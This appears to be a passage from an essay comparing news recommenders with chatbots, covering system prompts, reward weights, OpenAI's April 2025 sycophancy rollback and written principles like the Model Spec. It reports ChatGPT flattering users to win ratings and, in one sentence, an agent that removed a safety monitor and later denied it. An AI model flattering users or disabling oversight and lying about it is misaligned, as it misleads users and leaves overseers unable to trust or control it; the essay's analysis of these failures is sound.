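A recommender chooses among stories that journalists have already written and editors have usually checked, but a language model writes each answer when asked, so nobody can review the answers in advance or pin the best one to the top. The closest thing to a business rule is an instruction in the system prompt, like the one OpenAI added on the Sunday night. It takes effect quickly, but a model may follow it imperfectly, whereas a rule that removes an article from a list works every time.

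Reward weights are also harder to correct than the weights in a news recommender. An engineer at a newspaper can change λ and look at the new front page a minute later. At an AI developer, changing the weight of a reward signal means training the model again, and the effect may appear in conversations that have little to do with the original problem. OpenAI could act fast in April 2025 only because it still had the previous version to go back to.

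Feedback from users also differs in timing. Readers click a headline before they know whether the article is any good, while ChatGPT's users rate an answer they have seen. Ratings are therefore probably the better measure of quality for a recipe or a piece of code. But when the answer concerns the user's own plans or beliefs, the user may rate it highly because it flatters them.

Chatbots can also do more harm than news recommenders. A newspaper's recommender may narrow someone's reading or bury an important story, while a chatbot can respond to a person in crisis at any hour, for as long as they keep writing. OpenAI acknowledged after the withdrawal that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Models also increasingly take actions. Constantin describes a case that OpenAI disclosed a week before the October 2026 Spec appeared, in which an agent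 removed a safety monitor and later denied it.

One advantage AI developers have over newsrooms is their number of users. Het Financieele Dagblad had too few readers to detect a moderate loss of clicks, but a company with 500 million weekly users can detect very small changes in behaviour. OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy because it had not yet added one to its release process, not because it had too few users.

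### Can a model learn a value from prose?

Language models can also use written principles more directly than recommenders can. Stray argued against relying on prose because engineers must translate it into software and settle the value judgements it leaves open. An AI rater can apply the sentence "do not tell people what they want to hear" to thousands of answers, which a ranking formula can't do. In deliberative alignment, developers train a model on the text of the rules and have it reason about them before answering. These methods reduce the need for crude substitutes, such as counting people without a Wikipedia page as minority voices.

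Prose can also settle some conflicts between values more precisely than a weight can. The Model Spec asks for both warmth and honesty, and says the model should be polite but not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy. Under a formula that weighted warmth at 30% and honesty at 70%, a very warm lie could still score higher than a truthful but cold answer.

This answers part of Stray's objection, but an engineer or a model still has to interpret the words. If a model does it, the interpretation is harder to inspect than an engineer's formula. OpenAI writes that "be honest" is not a complete decision procedure, so it adds worked examples and test scenarios. These are close to the datasets and evaluation protocols that Stray wanted journalists and engineers to build together. The quality of the examples and scenarios matters as much as the wording of the principle. Mowshowitz complains that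 many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Understanding a principle does not settle how much weight it gets in training. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and the primary reward signal had kept sycophancy in check until other changes outweighed that signal. To prevent this, OpenAI would have needed a test that compared the model's answers with the principle, and a rule that a failed test could stop a popular release. Rewording the principle would not have been enough.
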